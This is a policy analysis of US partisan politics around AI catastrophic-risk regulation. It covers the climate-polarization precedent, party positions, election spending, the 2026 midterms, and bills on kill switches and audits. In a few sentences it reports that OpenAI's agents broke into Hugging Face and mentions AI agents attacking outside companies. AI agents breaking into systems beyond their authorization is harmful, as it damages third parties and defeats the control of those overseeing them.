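The evidence has serious limits. Only about 2% of the legislators replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators. With roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, a party gap of less than about 18 points could easily be chance, so the survey can detect large disagreements better than it can establish agreement. The case studies cover only laws that passed, and the laws they compare differ in several ways. For example, the 2021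 Illinois measure differed from its predecessor in its tool and its focus on race, and nobody can tell from the two votes which difference mattered more.

All of the data also predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and none of the laws dealt with catastrophic risk. The four triggers are best treated as a list of things to watch, since the study cannot show how strong each one is.

### How climate change lost its Republicans

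In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". Four years later the Senate approved the United Nations climate convention without a roll call. In 1997 about half of each party's voters told the polling company Gallup that global warming had already begun to have effects. Senators from both parties were wary of costly commitments that year, and voted 95 to 0 against the kind of treaty that became the Kyoto Protocol.

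The later votes show how Republican support for the main climate bills shrank.

| Date | Measure | Result | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | Senate vote on the McCain–Lieberman limits on emissions | Failed, 43–55 | 6 |
| June 2009 | House vote on the Waxman–Markey limits on emissions | Passed, 219–212 | 8 |
| August 2022 | Senate vote on the Inflation Reduction Act, with its clean energy subsidies | Passed, 51–50 | 0 |
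| September 2022 | Senate vote on the Kigali Amendment, a treaty change to phase down certain refrigerant gases | Passed, 69–27 | 21 |

Voters moved apart too. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. The gap opened at first mainly because Democrats grew more worried. The share of Republicans who told the Pew Research Center that there was solid evidence of warming then fell from 62% in January 2007 to 35% in October 2009. Democrats' belief also fell, probably in part because of the recession, but by much less.

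People who study the partisan split on climate change offer three main explanations. One is that voters respond to cues from politicians in both parties. Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president, became the best-known climate campaigner, and after 2008 Barack Obama and a Democratic Congress made limiting emissions a priority. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula analysed decades of news coverage and found that Republican doubts were related more to messages from Democratic politicians than from Republican ones. If they are right, Republican voters were mostly reacting against Democrats rather than following their own leaders.

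Another explanation is industry campaigning. From 1989 on, fossil fuel companies and manufacturers funded groups that questioned the science, and in the early 2000s the Republican pollster Frank Luntz advised his party to stress scientific uncertainty. From 2008 the conservative group Americans for Prosperity got hundreds of politicians to sign a pledge against climate taxes. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who accepted the science and proposed a carbon tax, lost his 2010 primary by a wide margin.

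The third explanation is the cost of the remedy. Limits on emissions raise the price of energy, and 44 House Democrats voted against the 2009 bill, many of them from districts that depended on coal or heavy industry. Party loyalty cannot explain those votes. The Kigali Amendment, which dealt with gases that warm the climate, also supports this explanation. Twenty-one Republican senators voted for it six weeks after all of them had opposed the Inflation Reduction Act. American manufacturers had replacement gases to sell and wanted the treaty, and few voters noticed any cost.

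Industry campaigning alone does not explain the timing, since it had been going on for almost two decades when most Republicans still accepted the evidence. Their acceptance fell sharply when a Democratic government was preparing an expensive law. Most likely, the bill made the cost concrete, its sponsors made it a Democratic cause, and industry groups punished the Republicans who might have supported it anyway.

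AI differs from climate in ways that could help keep it non-partisan. Oil companies mostly opposed limits on their product, while the heads of several AI companies say they want some. A limit on training frontier models would not raise petrol prices, although it could hurt the stock market and with it many people's pensions. But climate policy had prominent Republican sponsors for about twenty years before losing them, and binding limits on AI have never had as many.

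### Which triggers has AI set off?

Early disagreements over AI policy crossed party lines. In May 2024, *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* (Mehlman and Perault, 2024) described a split between people who trusted government to write good rules for AI and people who expected the rules to protect large companies from competition, with Democrats and Republicans on both sides. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, a Republican, sponsored an AI accountability bill together, although Thune had not supported Klobuchar's competition bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, both preferred strengthening existing agencies to creating a new one for AI.

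The parties moved quickly in the autumn of 2026. In mid-September, *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI Industry* (Wilkins, 2026) complained that neither party would take advantage of public distrust of AI companies. On 29 October, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reported a $4 million Democratic advertising campaign on AI against Republican incumbents in four competitive House districts. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The next day, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, said the party's first priorities should be regulation, a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, replied "Yes!" (MeriTalk, *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight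 in 120th Congress*).

Trump's cue to Republican voters is just as clear. He wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)", his administration's term for AI in general. In September, *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described him as being as committed to AI as a politician could be, with no interest in dystopian risks. But Trump also signed an accord that provides for safety auditors, and some Republicans in Congress have taken different positions from his, so Republican voters are getting mixed messages.

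The stakeholder trigger is the one that has most clearly occurred. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that technology donors mostly backed Republicans in 2026 and that Democrats campaigned against those donors. The politicians who responded to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic by calling for legislation were also mostly Democrats, and several of them may run for president, according to *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). But the industry is divided, and some of its money supports stricter rules, so a Republican who wants to follow business opinion can find companies on both sides.

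The parties divide more over stronger policy tools. Several states have considered bills modelled on the California and New York laws that make frontier developers disclose safety information. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* counts nine such bills, four from Democrats, four from Republicans and one with sponsors from both parties. Stronger tools are becoming associated with Democrats. Ansari wants a pause and a ban, Representative Ro Khanna has called for a federal agency and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants a regulator like the one that approves medicines.

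Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, is an important exception. He has proposed new liability rules for AI developers, and in November he became the highest-ranking Republican to support a national moratorium on data centres, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026). Other conservatives may respond as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, does in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). It accepts that a town may reject a data centre but objects to a national ban, partly because a ban would interfere with local decisions about land.

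Politicians are still competing to define the problem. Casar's statement after the election promised to protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", which combines catastrophic risk with hostility to the rich. That may well win Democratic votes, but it encourages Republicans to treat fear of losing control of AI as part of an economic programme they already oppose. Many Republicans define the problem as a race. Jace Yarbrough, newly elected to the House from Texas, said that America must win "the new space race" against China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

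This differs from solution aversion as Campbell and Kay describe it, because many of these voters dislike the remedy but still believe in the danger. If the argument about remedies goes on long enough, they may stop believing in the danger, as many Republicans did with climate change. Most of the AI polls date from before the election, so they cannot show whether this has begun.

AI does not yet belong to any one policy field. Data centres tie it to electricity bills and local planning. Opposition there crosses party lines, though in the NBC News exit poll 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. Competition with China ties AI to national security, an issue Republicans are comfortable with but Democrats also use. For example, James Talarico, the Democrat who won a Senate seat in Texas, wants stronger controls on exporting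 AI chips. Cybersecurity may be the most promising field for cross-party work. Representative Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, told MeriTalk that Congress should work across party lines on protecting federal systems and critical infrastructure. AI agents that break into outside companies are both a cybersecurity problem and a warning about loss of control, so legislators could address them in a bill without settling the argument about extinction.

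The conflict over the AI industry has become partisan and the conflict over strong tools is becoming so, but belief in catastrophic risk has not become partisan, at least among voters.

### Should advocates choose a party?

People who argue about this often use "bipartisanship" to mean two different things. An issue is non-partisan if someone's party does little to predict their position on it, while a bill is bipartisan if enough members of both parties vote for it. Either can happen without the other. Climate was among the most partisan issues in the country when 21 Republican senators voted for the Kigali Amendment. AI did not divide the parties in 2024, but the Klobuchar–Thune bill still did not become law.

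Some advocates want to keep the issue from becoming identified with either party. They would recruit sponsors, donors and experts from both sides, avoid alliances with movements that one party dislikes, and begin with modest measures such as incident reporting. They favor this approach partly because any law needs Republican votes in the Senate, and partly because a law with support from both parties is more likely to last. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act alone, for example, and in July 2025 Republicans repealed many of its energy tax credits without any Democratic votes.

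In *The Devil You Know*, Anton Leicht asks why technology investors on the right, such as the former Trump adviser David Sacks, criticize AI safety advocates much more harshly than they criticize people who worry about jobs or children's mental health. He argues that powerful Republicans share those other worries, so attacking them would start a fight inside the party. Safety advocates are outside the party, which makes them convenient enemies. On this view, a few influential Republicans who care about catastrophic risk would contribute more than their votes, because they would make it politically risky for their colleagues to mock the subject.

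The opposing school thinks an issue that neither party champions never reaches a vote. Party leaders decide which bills get time in Congress, and they prefer bills that help their side win. In the months before the 2026 election, for example, most voters in both parties wanted stricter rules, but neither party's leaders did much about it. Democrats gave the subject attention once they saw it could hurt Republicans. From January 2027 they will run the committees that can question AI companies.

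garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that partisan support does no harm to an issue that is already popular and prominent. When Democrats attacked Trump over his tariffs and the federal operation in Minneapolis, he retreated on both, because the policies were unpopular. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, many people on the right said that they disliked him but agreed. On this account, Democratic pressure could move Trump on AI by making his position expensive.

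The examples are suggestive but hand-picked. Trump also faced falling markets when he retreated on tariffs, and garrison admits that markets would push him the other way on AI. All the examples concern short fights over things people could see. Climate change is a less encouraging precedent. In 2007 a clear majority of Republicans accepted that the planet was warming, but the issue still became partisan when Democrats took it up. garrison's claim depends on AI being prominent as well as popular. Since so few people voted on it in November, Republican voters could still follow their leaders away from it with little political harm to either.

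A stronger version of the partisan case says that the Democrats are the issue's natural home, because they are readier to regulate companies and because office workers and students, who have much to lose from automation, lean towards them. The state legislators' answers in 2021 and 2022 fit this, since Democrats were much more favourable to formal regulation. But *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that the contest over AI is better understood as populism against institutions, and that Trump's movement has tied the Republicans to populism. That would leave room on the right for politicians like Hawley who dislike powerful technology companies, and would put some Democrats who trust established institutions on the companies' side. If so, making the issue a Democratic one would turn away some of its most useful allies.

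The 2026 election results do not settle whether AI risk can stay non-partisan. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, reports that two groups hostile to the AI industry targeted eleven candidates, all of whom lost. But Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that night, so any group that mainly opposed Republicans would have looked effective. The losses could still change politicians' behaviour if they believe the AI issue was the cause. A Republican who fears becoming the next target might vote for a moderate bill, or might conclude that its backers are simply Democrats.

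The advice about allies and tools has better support, at least for getting a first bill through. In the state cases, a focus on racial discrimination coincided with party conflict, and milder duties coincided with agreement. But a coalition that never mentions discrimination loses people who care about AI for that reason, and a law that only requires companies to report incidents may give Congress an excuse to stop there. Modest tools are a sensible start for someone who expects to have years to build on them, but much less so for someone who thinks, as Geoffrey Hinton does, that Congress has "maybe a year" to act. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, gave that warning shortly before Ansari said that action "can't wait until 2027", as reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

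Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump keeps his veto, so even if action is urgent, anyone who wants binding limits before January 2029 needs Republican support. Working only with Democrats can bring hearings and publicity now, and perhaps legislation in 2029. Even with a Democratic president, though, the party would have to overcome a filibuster or use a budget procedure that applies only to taxes and spending and would probably not cover a ban on training a model.

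Advocates can take different approaches. A Democratic committee chair can press AI companies in hearings while a Republican colleague sponsors a cybersecurity bill, each using language that suits their own voters. The risk is that the louder group defines the issue for everyone. A survey experiment on climate change found that Republican politicians who affirmed the science, against their party's apparent interest, were the most persuasive messengers. This suggests that supporting groups on the right should take priority while Democrats already have the attention.

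The two schools disagree less about funding than their views on partisanship suggest. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that political donations should go to candidates across the spectrum. He warns that narrow, visible spending provokes opponents and has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI. garrison, who sees little danger in partisan groups, also wants funding for right-wing organisations that work on AI risk, and expects that few would refuse it just because the donor also supports the left.

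## Who stands where in American party politics?

Republicans disagree mainly about whether the AI industry deserves their party's protection. Democrats mostly agree that the industry needs rules, but disagree about whether those rules should slow it down. On some questions, these divisions put populist Republicans closer to the Democratic left than to their own president.

### Republicans

Josh Hawley is the best-known populist critic of AI in the Senate. He argues that AI, as its owners are building it, works against ordinary workers and gives more power to a rich elite. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, complains that opening a nail salon in Washington requires more permissions than building the most dangerous technology in history. In 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee defeated a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. According to Politico's *Poll*, she said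 states had to be free to protect musicians and children until Congress passed its own law. That argument doesn't concern catastrophic risk, so her opposition to the ban doesn't show that she would vote for a limit on AI training.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who proposed the moratorium, compares AI to the early internet. He argues that American companies came to dominate the internet because Washington regulated it lightly while Europe did not. Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky focuses more on the race with China. He told a conference in October 2026 that a global pause would be hard to enforce and that "China's not going to stop". MeriTalk reports that Guthrie also opposed doing nothing. He wants rules aimed at specific dangers such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and he supports requiring a kill switch.

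Some Republicans in state government resent the White House for a different reason, its interference with state AI laws. The administration told Utah's Republicans that it opposed an AI safety bill by one of their own, Doug Fiefia. Fiefia called it disappointing that an unelected official in Washington would discourage a state from acting. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, also opposes Trump's efforts to override state AI laws.

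These dissenters have some support among Republican voters. In the poll Politico reported, only 13% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to leave AI to the market. Those who identified with MAGA split evenly, at 42% each, between making AI safe and developing it as fast as possible to beat China. Among his other voters, 54% put safety first even if China moved faster. A Republican senator who breaks with Trump on AI would therefore have many Republican voters' support, though probably less in a primary.

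### Democrats

Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, told the Senate it was "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts say people cannot control. He wants the government to treat AI development as a national emergency, WPXI reports. Greg Casar and Yassamin Ansari introduced a House version of his proposed ban on superintelligence. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, the bill would also halt the training of advanced models until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. Ansari backs the ban because she considers the industry "out of control", while Casar stresses the power of the billionaires who own it.

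Ted Lieu of California, who has a kill switch bill with a Republican, shares their worry that a system could "go rogue" but rejects their remedy. At the same conference as Guthrie, he agreed that slowing AI development was not an option. He defends the kill switch as a targeted measure that would not stop companies from building models or dictate how they build them.

Other Democrats are closer to the industry. Jimmy Panetta of California has concerns about AI but emphasises "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". Ben McAdams of Utah, whose campaign had a lot of help from an industry group, still wants federal guardrails because AI "could potentially cure cancer, but it could also destroy our kids". Democrats outside the party's left now talk about extinction too. Jon Ossoff, a senator from Georgia whom some Democrats see as a presidential candidate, used his victory speech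 to attack technology billionaires for building bunkers while warning of human extinction.

The left and the donors who worry about catastrophic risk can also oppose each other. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, faced a progressive challenger, Nida Allam, in her North Carolina primary. Miller and colleagues report that Foushee won with more than $1.6 million in support from a committee of Public First, a group that wants stricter AI rules and receives money from Anthropic.

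### The administration's position

Trump argues that the United States leads in AI and that losing the lead to China would be worse than the risks of keeping it. In November 2025 he asked for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and said that China could otherwise easily catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). His Executive Order 14409 includes measures against national security risks but rules out mandatory licences for new models. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law to protect children and intellectual property, keep electricity costs down, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, but the aims did not include preventing loss of control.

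After Dario Amodei called for slower development in September, Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He wrote that efforts to restrain AI and data centres were a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China (The Korea Times, *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI*, 2026). The same month, he told an audience in Los Angeles that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*).

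Trump does intervene in the AI industry, but he prefers to act against a particular company when he thinks it necessary instead of binding all of them by law. He boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The Pentagon had tried to label the company's models a security risk, and one of its more advanced models was under a temporary ban. Acting case by case can be faster than legislation, but it works only if the president recognises the danger and wants to act on it.

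Trump encourages "self-policing", and on 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies. The accord provides for outside auditors, internal controls and a board committee, but no court can enforce it. It does not rule out later regulation. It could also help supporters of a mandatory audit law, since six large companies can no longer easily argue that outside audits are unworkable.

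Six days after the Republicans' defeat in the November elections, newspapers reported that Trump had softened his position on AI rules. He told CBS's *60 Minutes*, "I don't mind guardrails," and said he was open to working with Democrats on them. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) also reports his condition that the rules must not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He did not name any rule he would accept. Incident reporting or a kill switch could meet his condition, but a limit on American AI training almost certainly could not unless it also applied to China.

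Trump justified the condition by wrongly claiming that China has no guardrails. The Chinese government makes companies register public chatbots and assess their security before launch. But those rules mostly concern what the chatbots may say, and they don't limit the training of frontier models.

### The case against binding limits

A limit on training also delays the benefits of the models it holds back. If better AI brought forward a treatment for a common cancer by one year, a one-year pause would lead to the deaths of people whom the treatment would have saved. Nobody could name those people, so a regulator would come under much less pressure to save them than to prevent an accident. Opponents of strict rules often cite nuclear power. Fear and heavy regulation helped stop the building of reactors, and countries burned coal instead, which has killed far more people than reactor accidents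 have.

Supporters of limits reply that people can recover from a delay but not from extinction. That is a good reply if the risk is several percent and a pause would remove much of it. But if the risk is tiny, or if researchers need access to more advanced models to learn how to make them safe, a pause would lead to deaths and reduce the danger very little.

Another objection is that large companies would write the rules for their own benefit. Audits, lawyers and secure buildings cost about the same for a small developer as for a large one, so only the large one can easily afford them. David Sacks, while he was Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture the regulators. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compares the situation to Prohibition, when bootleggers profited from the ban on alcohol that religious campaigners had supported on moral grounds.

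Legislators can reduce the risk that strict rules will protect leading AI companies from competitors by exempting small models. Casar and Ansari's bill, for example, applies only above a threshold of computing power, which the head of the new department would adjust every year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given millions of dollars to a group that opposes strict rules, which suggests he doesn't expect them to protect OpenAI from competitors. Smaller firms trying to catch up would still have reason to worry, because a limit on training would stop them at the threshold.

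The objection about state power is harder to answer. To enforce a limit on training, a government has to know who owns large numbers of advanced chips and what those chips are running. An official who can refuse permission to train a model can also punish a company for its politics, and the administration's treatment of Anthropic makes this a real concern. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands concentrates power and makes society more fragile. Independent courts and a regulator outside the president's control would help, but a future government could weaken both. Leaving AI unregulated could also concentrate power in whichever company gets furthest ahead.

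Guthrie's point about China is the most common objection in Congress. If American developers alone stopped, the first superintelligence might come from developers who answer to an authoritarian government, and it would not necessarily be safer. The argument is much weaker if China would accept equivalent limits that the United States could verify, and very strong otherwise.

All four objections apply mostly to a pause or a ban, and only weakly to a duty to report incidents. Opponents can still fear that Congress might follow such a duty with stricter rules, but that is an objection to the later rules.

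### Companies, unions, churches and critics

AI companies have taken opposite sides. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, the fundraising arm of Public First, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Brockman, Andreessen and Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz gave to Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules. But many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman dropped a plan to give the group another $25 million. Microsoft said in a code of conduct published in September that humans should control AI. Nvidia has lobbied against limits on chip exports to China.

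Unions are mainly concerned with jobs. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, have campaigned for state laws that require a human in heavy self-driving trucks, and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Unions could support a campaign against catastrophic risk where the same measure also protects workers, but even a perfectly safe AI system would be a disaster for them if it replaced half the workforce.

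Religious leaders could reach conservatives who distrust both unions and AI companies. Pope Leo XIV said in 2025 that he chose his name partly because Leo XIII had faced an earlier industrial revolution and AI was bringing a new one. That May, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical pastors who support Trump, wrote to Trump about AI. They supported AI that cures diseases but opposed machines smarter than humans that nobody knows how to control. Their letter made it possible for Trump's supporters to oppose superintelligence without opposing his wish to lead in AI.

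Safety groups have deliberately recruited from both parties. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, once managed a Republican senator's campaign.

Some people on the left who are very critical of AI companies still refuse to join a campaign about extinction. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that predictions of doom and of paradise both exaggerate what the products can do, and so help the companies that sell them. They want more attention on surveillance, bias, and the treatment of workers. Experiments have found little sign that reading about extinction makes people care less about such harms, but they don't address whether the predictions are exaggerated. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, which somewhat weakens the complaint about exaggeration,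 but a break-in is far less serious than extinction.

### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The widest alliance so far has formed around a statement that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports doing it.

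Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it, as did Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had been the country's most senior military officer; the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; Prince Harry and his wife Meghan; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. More than 100,000 people later added their names, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

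These people could agree partly because the statement is so short. It doesn't mention a new agency, a treaty, criminal penalties or the cost, and it doesn't say who would decide whether scientists agree. Casar and Ansari's bill has to cover such details, and it includes a federal department and prison sentences of up to 20 years. Bannon could sincerely want a prohibition and still reject that bill as an expansion of the federal government. The statement is good evidence that people in both parties fear superintelligence, but rather poor evidence that a law against it would win support from both.

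### The political money

Leading the Future copied a method from the cryptocurrency industry, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). It raises a very large fund, uses it to defeat a few opponents and gives generously to allies in both parties. The group's co-strategist Zac Moffatt says in Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* that it backs "pro-innovation" candidates who see the need for national rules on AI. Guardrails Alliance, which started in June 2026, campaigns against the industry's allies. The first two rows below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the last comes from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

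| Group | Reported spending | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won, with two races undecided |
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of the 17 candidates it backed won |
| Guardrails Alliance | More than $1 million against two candidates | Both lost |

The success rates are weak evidence of which side is more popular, because many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and no particular record on AI. The two large networks also mostly avoided the general election. According to HR NEWS's summary of an Intercept analysis of official records, the networks put $50.7 million into primaries and, by late October, only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

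Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, was the most prominent target. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him in a June Democratic primary for a House seat. He lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone cannot explain the result. Many people nevertheless took it as proof that the industry could end a critic's career. Leading the Future also lost some support because of the race. The race set off the protests at OpenAI over Brockman's donations, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he would not give again.

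In November, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help. So did Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has proposed testing AI systems for nuclear risks, though several other Republicans the group backed lost. Leading the Future's worst defeat was in South Carolina, where Darline Graham, a Republican, lost a Senate seat in a state Trump had won by 18 points. NDTV Profit reports that the network spent more than $4.1 million on her, while Miller and colleagues count $4.8 million from a closely linked committee.

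Campaign spending did not reliably win politicians' agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's new Republican governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. The money may be more useful for blocking bills, since 41 senators are enough to stop one. Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, nearly four times as much as the two networks combined.

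### Did AI decide any votes in November 2026?

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, with three House races still open on 24 November, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). With 259 seats, they are 31 votes short of overriding a veto in the House. They won 56% of the House vote to the Republicans' 42%, which NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026) calls the biggest margin since the elections after Watergate.

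There is decent evidence that the data centre issue helped the Democrats. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23% of voters in the NBC News exit poll called the centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted after attacking him for voting for tax breaks for data centre developers. The Republicans' own Senate campaign committee had warned that the centres were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia also took a hard line against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

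A survey of 1,000 adults in August found that people who opposed a data centre in their community preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%. Opponents are more likely to be Democrats, but the researchers still found a connection after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* presents this as a sign that the issue contributed to the result. It may have, but some people could have decided to vote Democratic first and then adopted the party's view.

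Other issues probably mattered much more. About two thirds of voters said Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and roughly eight in ten of those voted Democratic, according to Global News' *Here's how Trump and Republicans lost the U.S. midterms* (2026). More than half called government corruption crucial. CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted for Republican candidates. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott and the Senate candidate Ken Paxton turned against data centres before the election but lost.

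CNN's exit poll is weaker evidence against an AI effect than it looks, because AI was probably not among the options. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters — but Democrats aren't popular either* (2026) reports that voters named the economy (39%), democracy (32%), immigration (14%), health care, foreign policy and crime as their top concerns, and those six answers add up to 100%. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash. That is possible if data centres count as AI, but he cites no ranking.

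Public hostility to AI doesn't necessarily reflect fear of catastrophe. When opponents of data centres explained their reasons in their own words in the August survey, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or its makers, and that group would include people worried about jobs or privacy. Two thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good, but that answer covers every kind of harm.

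Ossoff talked about extinction and won easily, but so did Democrats who never mentioned it. Bores made AI safety central to his campaign and lost, but he was running against other Democrats, and the vote came a month before the public heard about the Hugging Face break-in. To find out whether campaigning on catastrophe wins votes, researchers would need to compare candidates who did so with similar candidates who did not, preferably in a year without a 14-point national lead.

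## How have cross-party coalitions formed in the United States, and what have they won?

Republicans and Democrats in Congress have twice stopped attempts to override state AI laws. By early December 2026 they had not passed a federal law limiting frontier AI, although they were close to passing one on the chips used to train it. Members of a blocking coalition can want quite different things because they only have to agree on stopping a measure. To pass one, an enacting coalition needs enough votes and an agreed text, which has to settle who enforces the law and what happens to existing state rules. Most of the AI bills in Congress have stalled over one of these two questions.

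### Stopping a ban on state laws

The first attempt at pre-emption came in 2025, in the Republicans' large tax and spending bill. The House version would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Republicans were using a budget procedure that a filibuster cannot stop, so opponents had to win over Republican senators.

Democrats and Republicans opposed federal limits on state AI laws for very different reasons, and catastrophic risk played only a small part. Democrats mostly objected that states would lose the power to protect consumers before Congress had put anything in its place. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn was concerned about musicians and children, and 17 Republican governors signed a letter defending their states' right to make their own laws.

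Ted Cruz tried to save the moratorium by letting states keep their AI laws if they gave up federal broadband money. At the end of June he and Blackburn agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for some laws on children and artists. She withdrew a day later because she thought the exceptions were too weak, and joined Democrats in moving to delete the whole provision. On 1 July the Senate did so by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), with Cruz voting for the deletion.

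Opposition to the moratorium was much smaller than the 99 votes suggest. Most Republican senators had been ready to pass the bill with the moratorium in it, and once its supporters knew it would fail, they had nothing to lose by voting with the majority. A handful of Republicans decided the outcome because the leadership needed their votes.

By November, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to pre-empt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). This time House leaders considered adding it to the annual defence bill, which needs Democratic votes in the Senate. Democrats refused, and Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis objected too. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill was the wrong place for it.

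Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that it also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. California had the most to lose because, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

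The senators who defeated the moratorium had no vote on the executive order that followed it. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but lawsuits and lost money can pressure a state to change one. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. Before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder law that mainly requires companies to give notice when they use AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not be the only reason for the change, because Colorado's governor had doubts about the original law from the start.

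### Bills in search of a majority

Several federal bills on advanced AI have sponsors from both parties. The table shows the main ones, along with two that do not.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | What it would do | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluation bill (S. 2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Set up a federal programme to assess and monitor advanced AI | Sponsors asked for a vote in September |
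| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Require a shutdown capability and let the government order its use | Introduced in July |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | Require a shutdown capability under company control | Paul (R) blocked quick passage in September |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require audits and incident reports; allow emergency orders to stop work on a model | Trahan is rewriting it without Obernolte's agreement |
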